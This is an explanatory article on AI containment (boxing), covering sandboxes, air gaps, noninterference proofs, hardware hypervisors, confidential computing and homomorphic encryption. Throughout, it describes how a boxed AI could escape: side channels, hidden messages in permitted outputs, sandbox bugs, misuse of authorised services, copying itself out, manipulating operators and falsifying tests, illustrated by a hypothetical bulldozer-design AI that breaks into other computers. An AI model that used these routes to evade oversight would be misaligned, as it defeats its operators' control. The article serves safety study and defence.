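# Containing advanced AI from outside or through its own goals

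## What containment means and where the restriction can sit

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the attempt to keep an AI from affecting the world in ways its operators have not approved. It is part of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and it matters most for AIs that can plan at least as well as people.

Containment can be external or internal. External containment is a restriction that something other than the AI enforces, and whether it holds does not depend on what the AI wants. Examples are a locked room, a computer with no network connection, and a program that inspects every outgoing message. Internal containment is a restriction that the AI represents and favours in its own goals or reasoning, so it would not escape even if it could.

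### Why anyone would box an AI

Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that probation, the natural alternative to a box, fails for an AI that can plan strategically. Under probation, developers watch an AI for a while and release it once it has a good record. If a strategic AI had aims its makers would object to, it could work out that behaving well during the trial would get it released, and the makers would then learn very little from the trial. Bostrom concludes that developers must have some method of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent, that is, far more capable than people.

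Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an unsafe AI under test might falsify the results, break into other computers, or hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software inside hardware devices. They use "containment" to mean the barriers that prevent this, without which a test means little. They see containment as temporary, because they hope that AIs will eventually learn what people value and help their makers correct them, and an AI that did both would not need to be contained. But they expect developers to get this wrong on the first try, and containment allows developers to discover the failure during testing.

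Others would keep the AI in the box and use it there. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is also easier to build. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-acting AI to carry their own values, so they would disagree about which AI was safe, but they would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper compares the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, a computer science measure defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The oracle's instructions take a much shorter description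 than a whole system of human values, so a safe oracle should be easier to build by many orders of magnitude.

The paper warns against taking that comparison too literally, and there is another reason for caution. "Stay in the box" is short in English because English speakers already know what a box is and what leaving one means. It is much less clear whether the instruction would stay short if someone had to write it out for a machine.

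Bostrom notes that a physical box is also easy to build, works for AI designs whose makers never thought about safety, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. The usual objection is that it only buys time. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, argues that a less careful developer may soon run a similar AI with no box at all. The notes also acknowledge that a contained AI might be useful enough to help its owners reach a more stable situation first.

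### Goals, utility functions and a bulldozer

Whether an AI would try to leave a box depends on how it chooses. A goal-directed AI chooses among actions by how well it expects each of them to serve a goal. The standard way to write a goal down precisely is a utility function, *u*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since one action can lead to several outcomes, the AI multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

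expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

It then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that such an AI "wants" something means that outcomes containing that thing score higher, and does not imply that the AI feels anything.

Suppose engineers install an AI on a single sealed machine, give it a list of available materials, and ask it to design a better bulldozer from them. The AI returns one design, and the run ends. The utility of an outcome is the number of cubic metres of earth the finished bulldozer moves in an hour. One design will certainly move 300. Another has a 0.8 probability of moving 400 and a 0.2 probability of breaking down and moving nothing, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 0 = 320. The AI returns the riskier design because its expected utility is higher.

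The AI also has an option that the engineers did not have in mind. It could try to take over a thousand computers elsewhere and use them to search for longer. The attempt has a 0.7 probability of working. If it works, it yields a design that moves 500; if it fails, the engineers scrap the project and no bulldozer moves anything. The expected total is 0.7 × 500 = 350, which is more than 320. The AI would choose the break-in because its utility function counts earth moved, not because it resents anyone or wants to be free.

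The two kinds of containment change different parts of this sum. External containment limits what the AI can bring about. If the designers cut every connection to the outside, the chance that the break-in succeeds falls from 0.7 to zero, so the option is worth nothing. Internal containment changes *u*. If the designers subtract 1,000 from every outcome in which the AI has used another computer, the option is worth 0.7 × (500 − 1,000) = −350, and the AI doesn't attempt the break-in even while it is still connected.

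### Approved channels and side channels

A boxed AI is one whose operators run it so that it can affect the outside only through approved channels, which are the inputs and outputs they intend it to have. The bulldozer AI has one approved input, for the request and the list of materials, and one approved output, for the design.

A side channel is any other path by which the AI's computation can affect the outside world or pass information to it. In Bostrom's example, a machine with no robotic arms and no network port might still move the electrons in its circuits in patterns that emit radio waves, which nearby receivers could pick up. A Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, closes that path. But Bostrom warns that people could easily have overlooked this problem and may be overlooking others like it. Power consumption, memory use and the traces a program leaves on a machine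 after shutdown also carry information. If the bulldozer AI crashes halfway through and an engineer studies the crash to find the cause, the engineer is getting information from the AI through a channel that nobody approved.

An AI in complete isolation is useless because it has no effect on the world, and observing it ends the isolation. So a box always has at least one opening, and the operators have to decide how wide to make it. For this reason Bostrom divides boxing into physical containment, which restricts the system to specific outputs, and informational containment, which limits what information may leave the box. For example, engineers who let an AI output a bulldozer design of any length have contained it physically. If they let it answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given design would work, they have also gone a long way towards containing it informationally.

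### What the AI can do and what it wants to do

Most later writers build on a division between capability control and motivational control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes capability control as holding the AI by securing it physically or by limiting the information it can receive or send. Motivational control shapes the AI's motives so that it has no propensity to harm people; the plainest example is a rule to stay in the box. The paper adds a looser group, checks and balances, for methods that catch an AI misbehaving, such as verifying a random sample of its past answers.

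The paper explains capability control by comparing the AI to a prisoner. Solitary confinement controls a dangerous person by denying them contact with the outside world, and a box controls an AI by restricting its means of influence. But a prisoner who can talk to a guard still has influence outside the cell, and the paper rates social engineering, which means persuading or tricking people into doing things, as an oracle's most dangerous tool.

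Bostrom keeps the division in *Superintelligence* but renames one half "motivation selection", which shapes what the AI wants to do. The other half, capability control, limits what the AI can do and includes boxing. Motivation selection includes an approach he calls domesticity, which gives the AI final goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. (A final goal is one the AI pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else.) A domestic AI would be motivated to act on a small scale, within a narrow context and by a limited set of means.

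Bostrom argues that domesticity makes the designers' task easier. To specify how a superintelligence should behave in general, they would have to settle every trade-off in every situation that could arise. Specifying how it should behave in one situation might be feasible, but even then the obvious goals can go wrong. An oracle whose only goal is to answer as accurately as possible has a reason to make sure that people ask it easy questions. Bostrom suggests giving it the goal of answering correctly while affecting the world as little as possible, apart from the effects of giving an accurate and non-manipulative answer. He also suggests simpler limits, such as having the AI use only a stored body of information, take no more than a fixed number of computational steps, and stop after answering a single question. The bulldozer AI, with its one machine, one list and one answer, roughly fits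 such a goal.

Boxing and domesticity are easy to combine. The box makes the AI unable to escape, and its goal makes it unwilling to try. Bostrom expects two independent safeguards to work better than one, other things being equal.

### Who enforces the limit, and who has to understand it

People easily confuse three questions about any limit on an AI: who enforces it, who must have a concept of it, and what happens if the AI's goals conflict with it.

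A steel door and the lack of a network cable can restrict an AI to using only one machine. The designers need a concept of this limit, because they have to know which paths lead out, but the door works without one. Nobody has to decide exactly what counts as the AI either, because the door holds whatever is in the room, including copies.

A monitoring program could enforce the limit instead. Bostrom describes one example, a fake network port that shuts the system down if the AI tries to use it. Enforcement is still external, but someone has to write a test for the forbidden event that a simple program can run. Such a program can easily detect a signal reaching the port, but it can't easily tell whether a bulldozer design contains a hidden message.

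If designers put the limit into the AI's goals, the AI itself needs a concept of this machine, of other machines, and of the difference between using another machine and leaving it alone. These concepts also have to match what the designers meant, including in cases they never considered. Bostrom raises this difficulty for domesticity, arguing that if the AI's measure of its impact does not match human standards of what counts as large or small, the AI will make bad trade-offs while doing just what its goal requires.

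An external barrier is equally strong whether the AI is hostile or docile, although only a hostile AI will look for weaknesses in it. The AI's goals matter more with internal containment, because they are the containment. If its makers give it a different utility function from the one they intended, it may have no restriction at all.

Bostrom classes incentive methods as capability control, but they are not external containment as defined above, so capability control is the broader category. For example, engineers might promise the bulldozer AI something it values for as long as it stays put, and withhold the reward if it tries to leave. They enforce this arrangement from outside, but it works only if the AI expects to gain more from the reward than from escaping, whereas external containment must hold whatever the AI wants.

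### What a capable optimiser can do

The hard case for any of these methods is a capable optimiser, a system that searches a very large set of strategies and picks the one that best serves its goal. A strategy here is any course of action open to the AI, including those its designers didn't think of.

Babcock and colleagues adopt the thesis that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals that help it reach that goal, among them self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, since an AI that has been switched off or deprived of computing power achieves little. They add that even if the thesis is false, it gives an upper bound on how hard containment could be.

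A capable optimiser also learns a great deal from little information. Bostrom imagines an AI given only facts about peptide chemistry. It might use its makers' choice of facts to infer the state of human science, the instruments chemists use and something about the minds that designed them. A list of steel grades and hydraulic fittings is no less informative, so the bulldozer AI may well form a fairly accurate idea of the engineers who will read its answer, and it can choose the answer with them in mind.

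None of this makes an AI all-powerful. Bostrom gives the example of a program that looks for proofs by trying every combination of five axioms. A five-line proof has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible combinations, which is trivial to search. A fifty-line proof has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for the fastest supercomputers. A capable optimiser can avoid such a search by exploiting structure in the problem, but where there is no structure to exploit, it faces the same limit as anyone else.

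In the bulldozer problem, the AI has many strategies to choose from. It could design a better blade or a lighter frame. It could also put a program of its own in the bulldozer's control unit, which the engineers would then build and switch on themselves. Or it could tell them in a covering note that two more days on a larger computer would double the bulldozer's output. The AI compares all of these strategies by how much earth the bulldozer moves in an hour.

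## Software sandboxes and isolated hardware

The designers of the bulldozer AI made the break-in worthless by cutting every connection to the outside. Isolating a program on a real computer takes more than unplugging a cable, because the program runs inside several layers of software and hardware, each with its own openings. Engineers built most of these layers to protect ordinary programs from one another, and people boxing an AI start with the same tools.

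### From the process to the shielded room

The innermost layer is process isolation. A process is a running program. The operating system's core, the kernel, gives each process a number and its own region of memory, and a process must make a request to the kernel to open a file or send data over a network. A sandbox is a list of the requests that the kernel will block from a particular process. It works only if the kernel has no exploitable mistakes, and a general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code that could contain them. The kernel identifies the AI only by its process number. Any process the AI starts gets a different number, so the sandbox has to apply the same restrictions to those processes too.

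A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. Even if the AI takes over that operating system, it controls only a simulated disk and network card, and software on the real computer (the host) decides how to handle each request to them. On a desktop, the host usually runs an ordinary operating system as well, so the designers have to trust that too. The AI is now whatever runs in a certain range of the host's memory, including every process it starts and every copy of itself it makes there.

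A hypervisor is software that divides a computer among virtual machines. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, without an ordinary operating system beneath them, which leaves far less code to trust. They control memory, processor time and access to devices, and they also identify the AI by its memory range. But virtual machines on one chip still share its hardware. In *Guillotine*, a proposal for a hypervisor that could hold a dangerous AI, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) point out that a processor's caches and other internal structures may contain traces of both the virtual machine's work and the hypervisor's, and that these can leak to the virtual machine.

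Developers who don't want to share a chip can give the AI its own machine and keep it off every network, which engineers call an air gap. People then have to carry everything in and out, so the isolation depends on what they carry and plug in. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warn in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that developers may create connections by accident while working around technical problems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) A large AI also needs many machines, so in their 2017 guidelines Babcock and colleagues expect it to run on an isolated cluster in one data centre, with the computers connected to each other but not to the internet.

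A shielded room adds control over radio signals, like Bostrom's Faraday cage on a larger scale. It depends on its walls, its wiring and people keeping the door shut, and everything inside it counts as part of the AI. Babcock and colleagues note that the shielding technology exists but that its users are mainly military.

Outer layers of containment use a cruder definition of "the AI", but one that is easier to get right. Identifying the AI by its process number can leave out a helper program that it has recruited. A wall encloses everything behind it, including whatever else the developers keep there.

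The software layers have a poor record. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had a critical flaw in the previous two years. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues report in *Airlock* (2026) that AI agents (AIs that carry out tasks by running programs and using online services) have since escaped from both sandboxes and virtual machines through bugs and careless settings.

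### Lampson's bill

Even a sandbox with no bugs can leak data through output it is supposed to allow. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to let the program do its job without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, but the owner needs a copy of the bill in order to be paid, and the program could encode the data in the amount.

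If a bill can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 10,000, it can convey log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the service can charge only one of four fixed prices, the bill can convey 2 bits. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, he proposed that the customer calculate the bill from published prices and that the service keep only the right to refuse the job. Companies already buy things this way with purchase orders.

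Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the service can write something for another program to read later. Covert channels are effects not intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the computer. Both are side channels. Legitimate channels, such as the service's bill, are approved channels that carry extra information. Lampson believed that designers could block all three, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

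The bulldozer design is a channel out of the sandbox, like the bill in Lampson's example, because the engineers have to receive it and the AI chooses what is in it. Lampson's remedy doesn't work here, because it requires the customer to work out the bill without the service's help, and engineers who could work out the design without the AI would have no use for the AI. They can reduce the number of bits the design carries by restricting its form, for example by insisting on standard parts and round dimensions. But some capacity always remains, because the AI is useful only if it makes choices that the engineers can't make for themselves. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a strategic program can use even a very small remaining capacity for whatever does the most harm.

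### Noninterference as an equation

Lampson stated his problem in prose, but in 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined mathematically what it means for one user of a computer to have no effect on another. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on their paper, stresses that they separated the model, which describes what a system does, from the policy, which states what its users require. A verifier then proves that the model satisfies the policy. SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* gives the policy in words: one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards.

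To write this as an equation, let *w* be any sequence of commands from users A and B. Let out(B, *w*) be what B's screen shows after the machine has run the whole sequence from its starting state. Let *w* − A be the same sequence with A's commands deleted. Then A does not interfere with B if

out(B, *w*) = out(B, *w* − A), for every possible sequence *w*

So B's screen must look just as it would if A had never touched the machine.

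Suppose A is an AI and B is a clerk who uses the same computer. Each has one command, "save", which stores one item. The machine counts A's and B's items separately, and B's screen shows only B's count. After the sequence A, A, B, B, the screen shows 2. Without A's commands, the sequence is B, B, and the screen still shows 2. Only B's commands change B's count, so removing A's commands from any sequence leaves B's screen the same, which means that A does not interfere with B.

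Now suppose both users share one disk that has room for three items, and "save" does nothing when the disk is full. After A, A, B, B, the clerk's second item doesn't fit and the screen shows 1. After B, B alone, it shows 2. The two sides of the equation differ, so A interferes with B through the shared limit, although the AI never opened any of the clerk's files. The designers can fix this by giving each user a separate disk with room for two items. The clerk's count then depends only on the clerk, but disk space goes unused whenever one user doesn't need it.

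Strict noninterference would also stop the bulldozer AI from delivering a design, because what the engineers saw would depend on the AI's actions. They need a weaker policy that lets the AI influence them only through a gate, such as a program that checks the design's format. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 report from SRI, extends the 1982 definition to such policies. Security researchers call them intransitive because the AI may influence the gate and the gate may influence the engineers, but the AI may not influence the engineers directly.

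### What a verified kernel guarantees

An equation that covers every possible sequence needs a proof, because infinitely many sequences can't all be tested. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) sets out a method for kernels that several users share. The verifier proves that what each user perceives is indistinguishable from what a private machine could have produced. In the disk example, the version with separate disks would pass and the version with one disk would fail.

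seL4 is a microkernel, which is a kernel that its designers have cut down to a few essential functions, and its developers wrote a correctness proof that a computer can check step by step. The core of such a proof is a theorem that the kernel's code does nothing its specification doesn't allow. Mickens and colleagues cite seL4 as a demonstration that developers can prove a hypervisor free of buffer overflows (writing past the end of a region of memory), memory leaks and functions that never finish. These are the sort of mistakes through which programs usually escape. Mickens and colleagues want the same treatment for any hypervisor that holds a dangerous AI, although they admit that the work is notoriously laborious. Ruling out such mistakes doesn't establish containment by itself. Someone also has to show that the specification keeps programs apart, because a kernel could follow a leaky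 specification perfectly.

The theorem is about a mathematical description of the processor, which lists what each instruction does to memory. If the real chip behaves differently, the AI may get out even though the theorem is true. Ordinary programs have already exploited such differences. Babcock and colleagues mention RowHammer, a known hardware fault that lets a program corrupt memory just by computing. Attackers have triggered it from inside a JavaScript interpreter, the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. A theorem also cannot rule out one program slowing another down if the description of the machine includes no clock. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so the designers have to include these devices in the description or turn that ability off.

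Still, verifying a kernel narrows where designers have to look for escape routes. Instead of lying anywhere in the code, an escape route can only run through the specification or the hardware, which engineers can list and examine.

### What an AI container has to do

A secure kernel covers only part of what developers need when they test an AI. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and tries to get the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the maximum for its four-byte field. An AI that found the same trick might then look for bugs in the console emulator, since a larger score may be possible on the underlying computer. After two escapes, each bringing an enormous reward, it would be running on a server and exploring its surroundings.

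They conclude that a container for such an AI should meet six requirements:

- It should block unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference, deleted files that are still on a disk, and anything the AI stores from one test to the next.
- Logs and debugging tools should show the computation that really took place, with no chance for the AI to edit them.
- Developers should be able to install checks that stop the AI when something looks wrong, and the AI should be unable to remove these checks or study them closely.
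- A run with the same inputs should give the same result, so that developers can repeat odd behaviour and investigate it.
- After a test, the developers should be able to return the hardware to a clean state.
- Tests that run at the same time should have no way of communicating with each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the other five, since a disconnected AI could still falsify its test results. In 2016, the paper found no existing software that met all six requirements.

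Babcock and colleagues also grade containment by how much it burdens the developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the AI or the people working on it, and heavy containment severely hinders one or the other. Their 2017 guidelines instead define heavy containment by its strength, meaning its designers have strong theoretical reasons to think that even a superintelligent AI could not get around it. The examples given are an AI that can answer only a few yes-or-no questions in securely shuffled order, an AI that runs under encryption, and a data centre in a very inaccessible place. Firewalls and virtual machines are light, and specialised hardware is medium. The two ways of grading usually agree, but a remote data centre, for example, is very expensive and does not control what its staff take home.

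The guidelines sort existing mechanisms into five categories: air gaps, restrictive programming languages, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. They advise developers to combine mechanisms from different categories, because two from the same category tend to share weaknesses. If each layer also has a tripwire, a check that halts the AI when it detects something suspicious, an AI that breaks one layer loses its progress before it can start on the next. Some tripwires check technical facts, such as whether the AI has modified its own code. Others check the meaning of the AI's thoughts, for example to detect a plan to deceive the developers. The guidelines leave these for later because they depend on how the AI represents its thoughts. The main difficulty, according to the guidelines, is adapting these mechanisms to a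 cluster of connected machines, which they weren't designed for. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most modern AI runs, make this harder because their drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the machine.

### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues propose applying the separate-disks repair to the processor. A machine would have model cores that run only the AI and hypervisor cores that run only the hypervisor, with no wire connecting a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also stop the AI from adding new executable code.

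A model core can't operate any device directly. To use a network or a disk, the AI writes a request into shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. Mickens and colleagues call each such channel a port, and the AI has only the ports that the hypervisor grants it. GPUs, which do most of an AI's calculating, are also behind ports, so the hypervisor would have to supervise the traffic between them and the AI. The proposal includes no prototype and no measurement of the overhead of this supervision.

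If the software fails, physical measures take over. The six levels of isolation, from least to most severe, are normal operation, extra restrictions, closing all ports, unplugging the machine, destroying its cables, and destroying the whole installation by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. Seven administrators control the level. Five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it, so an AI that persuaded only a few of them could not loosen its isolation. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the machine goes offline.

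Guillotine's designers have to trust the special chips, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a detector of misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box because they deliberately leave open what counts as rogue behaviour. Guillotine gives operators many ways to respond to a dangerous AI, but someone else has to work out when to use them. The hypervisor also needs a test of whether a request is "reasonable", which is hard to write for anything subtler than a malformed message.

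### Confidential machines

Two designs from late 2026 build on an existing hardware feature called a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose contents the chip protects even from the operating system. In a process called attestation, the chip can also sign a hash of what that part contained when it started. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes.

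Abdollahi and colleagues use two protected virtual machines. One holds the agent with its tools and subagents, and the other, the Airlock machine, holds a supervisor. The agent's machine has one file device and one network device, and the Airlock machine operates both. The supervisor checks each request against a policy the user wrote. It also keeps the user's real passwords and gives the agent fake ones, which it swaps for the real ones in approved requests. A log of everything goes to a remote ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger records it. The policy is meant to hold even if the agent controls its entire virtual machine and the host computer is helping it.

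No commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured performance on a development board that imitated them in software. On 12 agent tasks, the average time to finish rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 with the ledger. Agents spend most of their time waiting for the language model to reply, which hides much of the delay. The slowdown looks similar where the model itself runs on protected hardware. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the overhead on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs below 7% for most queries to a language model, and close to zero for larger models. Hardware isolation now ranks as fairly light on the 2016 scale of overhead.

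In the other design, *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), the language model also runs inside the protected hardware, so that regulators can test an AI without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For each user request, the system lists the permitted tools and operations, and a monitor blocks any other action. A second language model judges whether the actions comply with regulations. KNOX protects against outsiders who plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, but it assumes that the models come from trusted sources. Boxing requires treating the agent itself as a possible enemy from the start, as Airlock does.

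### Where the guarantee stops

Both designs treat attacks by someone with physical access to the machine as out of scope. Neither Abdollahi and colleagues nor the manufacturers whose chips they rely on can promise that no side channel remains, and Airlock's stated guarantees don't cover some timing channels and some effects of competition for shared hardware. Physical side channels, such as power consumption and radio emission, also remain. Guillotine's separate cores remove the channels that need a shared chip, but the AI and the hypervisor would presumably still share a building and an electricity supply. Approved channels can also carry hidden messages, and chip design has no effect on those.

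Tools weaken the guarantee much faster than physics does. Suppose the engineers let the bulldozer AI send its designs to an online service that simulates how well they dig. The service accepts small programs along with each design and runs them on a thousand computers. If the AI sends a program that searches for better designs, it gets the thousand computers it wanted by sending only permitted messages to a permitted address. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees. They have little choice, because the supervisor can check where a message goes but can't control what happens there.

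Lampson's rule was that if a confined program calls another program, either the customer must trust the second program or someone must confine it too. The engineers can't confine a company's simulation service, so they have to trust it or do without it. The same reasoning applies to people. An engineer who installs the AI's software in a bulldozer's control unit is acting for the AI outside the box, and nobody proposes to confine the engineer. Mickens and colleagues suggest that a Guillotine machine announce itself whenever it connects to another computer, so that whoever is at the other end can be suspicious, though this helps only if they act on the warning. The machine would also refuse connections from other Guillotine machines, to stop several AIs from improving one another.

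### A boundary, its channels and a copy outside

With all these barriers, as with the steel door, the designers have to specify where the boundary runs, which channels cross it, and what may pass through each one, but nobody has to supply a self-definition, a rule for deciding whether a given program is the AI. Lampson observed that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program" but something that others impose on it when it runs, and they can do so without knowing anything about the program.

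Airlock's attestation identifies each virtual machine by a hash of what the machine contained when it started, which is not the same as identifying the AI. The hash changes if one character in a settings file changes, though the AI is hardly different, and it stays the same however much the AI changes after starting. In Airlock's own tests, the language model wasn't even inside the sandbox. The agent called GPT-6.1 Sol over OpenAI's public interface, so the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the barrier surrounded the program that acted on its output. The barrier could still work, because it controls whatever is inside, whether or not that amounts to "the AI".

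If the bulldozer AI copies itself within its virtual machine, the copy is under the same restrictions. If it tries to send a copy out, the copy has to go through a channel like any other data. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If each design the AI returns can hold one kilobyte, an AI of that size would need 810 million designs to send itself out. The barrier slows the copy this much without having to recognise it as a copy. A short program that does some of the AI's work would get through much sooner, though the barrier would treat it as data too.

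A sandbox can hold an AI on one machine while another team runs the same weights on a machine with an internet connection. Most people would then say that the AI is loose, even though the sandbox still works. The developers have succeeded if they only wanted to control what happens on their own machine. But if they wanted no instance of this AI to run free, they need a rule for what counts as an instance. The rule would have to cover a version with some further training, or a compressed version that answers nearly all questions the same way, and the developers would have to apply it to other people's computers.

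Hardware can help contain copies of an AI, but only in part. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that anti-cloning guarantees built into protected hardware matter because they prevent covert copying of models. These guarantees don't protect weights that someone copied before putting them in the hardware. To cover other copies, Mickens and colleagues propose that governments legally require dangerous models to run on machines like Guillotine. The law would have to define which models it covers, and they point to measures in the European Union's AI Act such as a model's size, the amount of its training data and its level of autonomy. Containing every copy therefore requires a definition of the AI, but regulators and developers can write and apply it from outside, without the AI having to understand it.

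## Running the AI under encryption

Every barrier described so far leaves the AI's computation unencrypted somewhere on the machine. The chip moves the AI's data in readable form, and those movements can affect a radio receiver, a power meter or a faulty memory chip. Another approach encrypts the AI's code, working memory and output for the whole run, so that nothing outside depends detectably on what the AI is computing.

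Ordinary encryption doesn't help, because a computer has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the secret key compute on data while it stays encrypted. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody knew how to do it securely for every computation until Craig Gentry found a method in 2009.

### Arithmetic on hidden bits

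Marten van Dijk, Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan later devised a version that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, someone picks two random numbers, a small one *r* and a large one *q*, and calculates

*c* = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*

The result *c* is the ciphertext. To decrypt it, the key holder divides by *p*, takes the remainder (a number from 0 to *p* − 1), and looks at whether it is odd or even:

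*m* = (*c* mod *p*) mod 2

Dividing by *p* leaves a remainder of *m* + 2*r*, which is odd if *m* is 1 and even if *m* is 0. Cryptographers call *m* + 2*r* the noise. Decryption works as long as the noise is smaller than *p*.

With *p* = 101, *r* = 2 and *q* = 7, the bit 1 encrypts to 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. With the same *p* but *r* = 3 and *q* = 5, it encrypts to 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. The ciphertexts have noise 5 and 7, and a reader can't tell from them that they encrypt the same bit.

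Their sum is 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. Since 12 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, which is the XOR of the two bits (1 only when exactly one of them is 1). The product of the two numbers is 364,544, which leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. This is the AND of the two bits (1 only when both are 1). Whoever does the arithmetic doesn't need to know the bits or the key. XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any computation of fixed length, including running an AI.

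The noise makes the key hard to find. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 707 and 505, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor would give 101 in three steps. The same method gives 8 for 712 and 512, which doesn't reveal the key. Recovering *p* from numbers that are only close to its multiples is called the approximate common divisor problem. The scheme's security depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves this problem.

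A three-digit key is useless in practice. The suggested sizes depend on a security level λ, chosen so that known attacks take roughly 2^λ steps. The noise is λ bits long, the key λ² bits and *q* λ⁵ bits. At λ = 100, the key has 10,000 bits, and each encrypted bit takes up about ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. Later schemes are far more compact, but they still make the data much larger.

Anyone can encrypt under this scheme without knowing *p* if the key holder publishes a list of encryptions of 0 as a public key. To encrypt a bit, a person adds randomly chosen entries from the list to the bit.

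An encrypted program also has to run as a fixed circuit, a list of XOR and AND steps that the operators write out in advance. It can't stop early or skip part of its data, because that would reveal something about the data. So the running time and the length of the output are the same whatever the AI does, and neither can carry a message.

### Bootstrapping

The scheme starts giving wrong answers if the computation goes on for long. Suppose the computer multiplies 712 × 512 × 712. All three ciphertexts hide a 1, so the answer should be 1. But the noise is now 5 × 7 × 5 = 175, which is more than 101, so the remainder is 175 − 101 = 74. Since 74 is even, the key holder gets 0. Adding ciphertexts makes the noise grow slowly, but multiplying them multiplies the noise, and an AI's computation involves a great many multiplications in sequence.

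Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to run the decryption procedure itself under encryption. Decryption is a computation like any other, with the bits of the ciphertext and the key as inputs and the hidden bit as output. The key holder makes a second key, encrypts the first key under it, and gives the result to the computer. When a ciphertext's noise gets close to the limit, the computer encrypts the ciphertext's bits under the second key and runs the decryption procedure on them. This removes the first layer of encryption and its accumulated noise. The result is the same hidden bit encrypted under the second key, with only the noise added by running the decryption procedure. The computer never has access to the unencrypted bit or to either unencrypted key.

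Suppose this step had reduced the noise of the product in the example from 35 to 7. Multiplying by another ciphertext with noise 5 would then have given a noise of 35, which is below 101 and correctly odd. The computer can continue calculating indefinitely if it refreshes its ciphertexts often enough.

Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure, plus one more step, before the noise becomes too large. The integer scheme can't quite do this, because dividing by *p* involves multiplying long numbers. Its designers solved this by publishing a hint, a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to almost exactly 1/*p*. The computer can use the list to do most of the division in advance, leaving only a short addition. But this adds a second hardness assumption, that finding those few numbers is hard. A third is needed if the designers save effort by encrypting a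 key under itself instead of making a long chain of keys. Cryptographers know of no attack on this shortcut for the usual schemes, but they find it difficult to prove safe.

### Christiano's protocol

Gentry's method was a year old when Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using it to hold a dangerous AI. He imagines that researchers have an AI called Hal, which is clever enough to design a safe AI but might destroy the world if they simply ran it. He also assumes they have a program that can check whether an AI is safe. The protocol then goes as follows:

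1. The operators generate a public key and a secret key, and isolate the secret key from the machine that will run Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's code, and any information about the world they want Hal to have, with the public key.
3. The machine runs Hal under encryption for a set time. Hal can write an answer, but the answer is encrypted too.
4. The operators destroy Hal and keep only the encrypted answer.
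5. The machine runs the checking program on the answer, still under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit, which is 1 if the answer passes.
6. The key holder decrypts that bit and nothing else. If it is 0, the operators get no answer.
7. If it is 1, the machine runs the new AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only what the new AI outputs.

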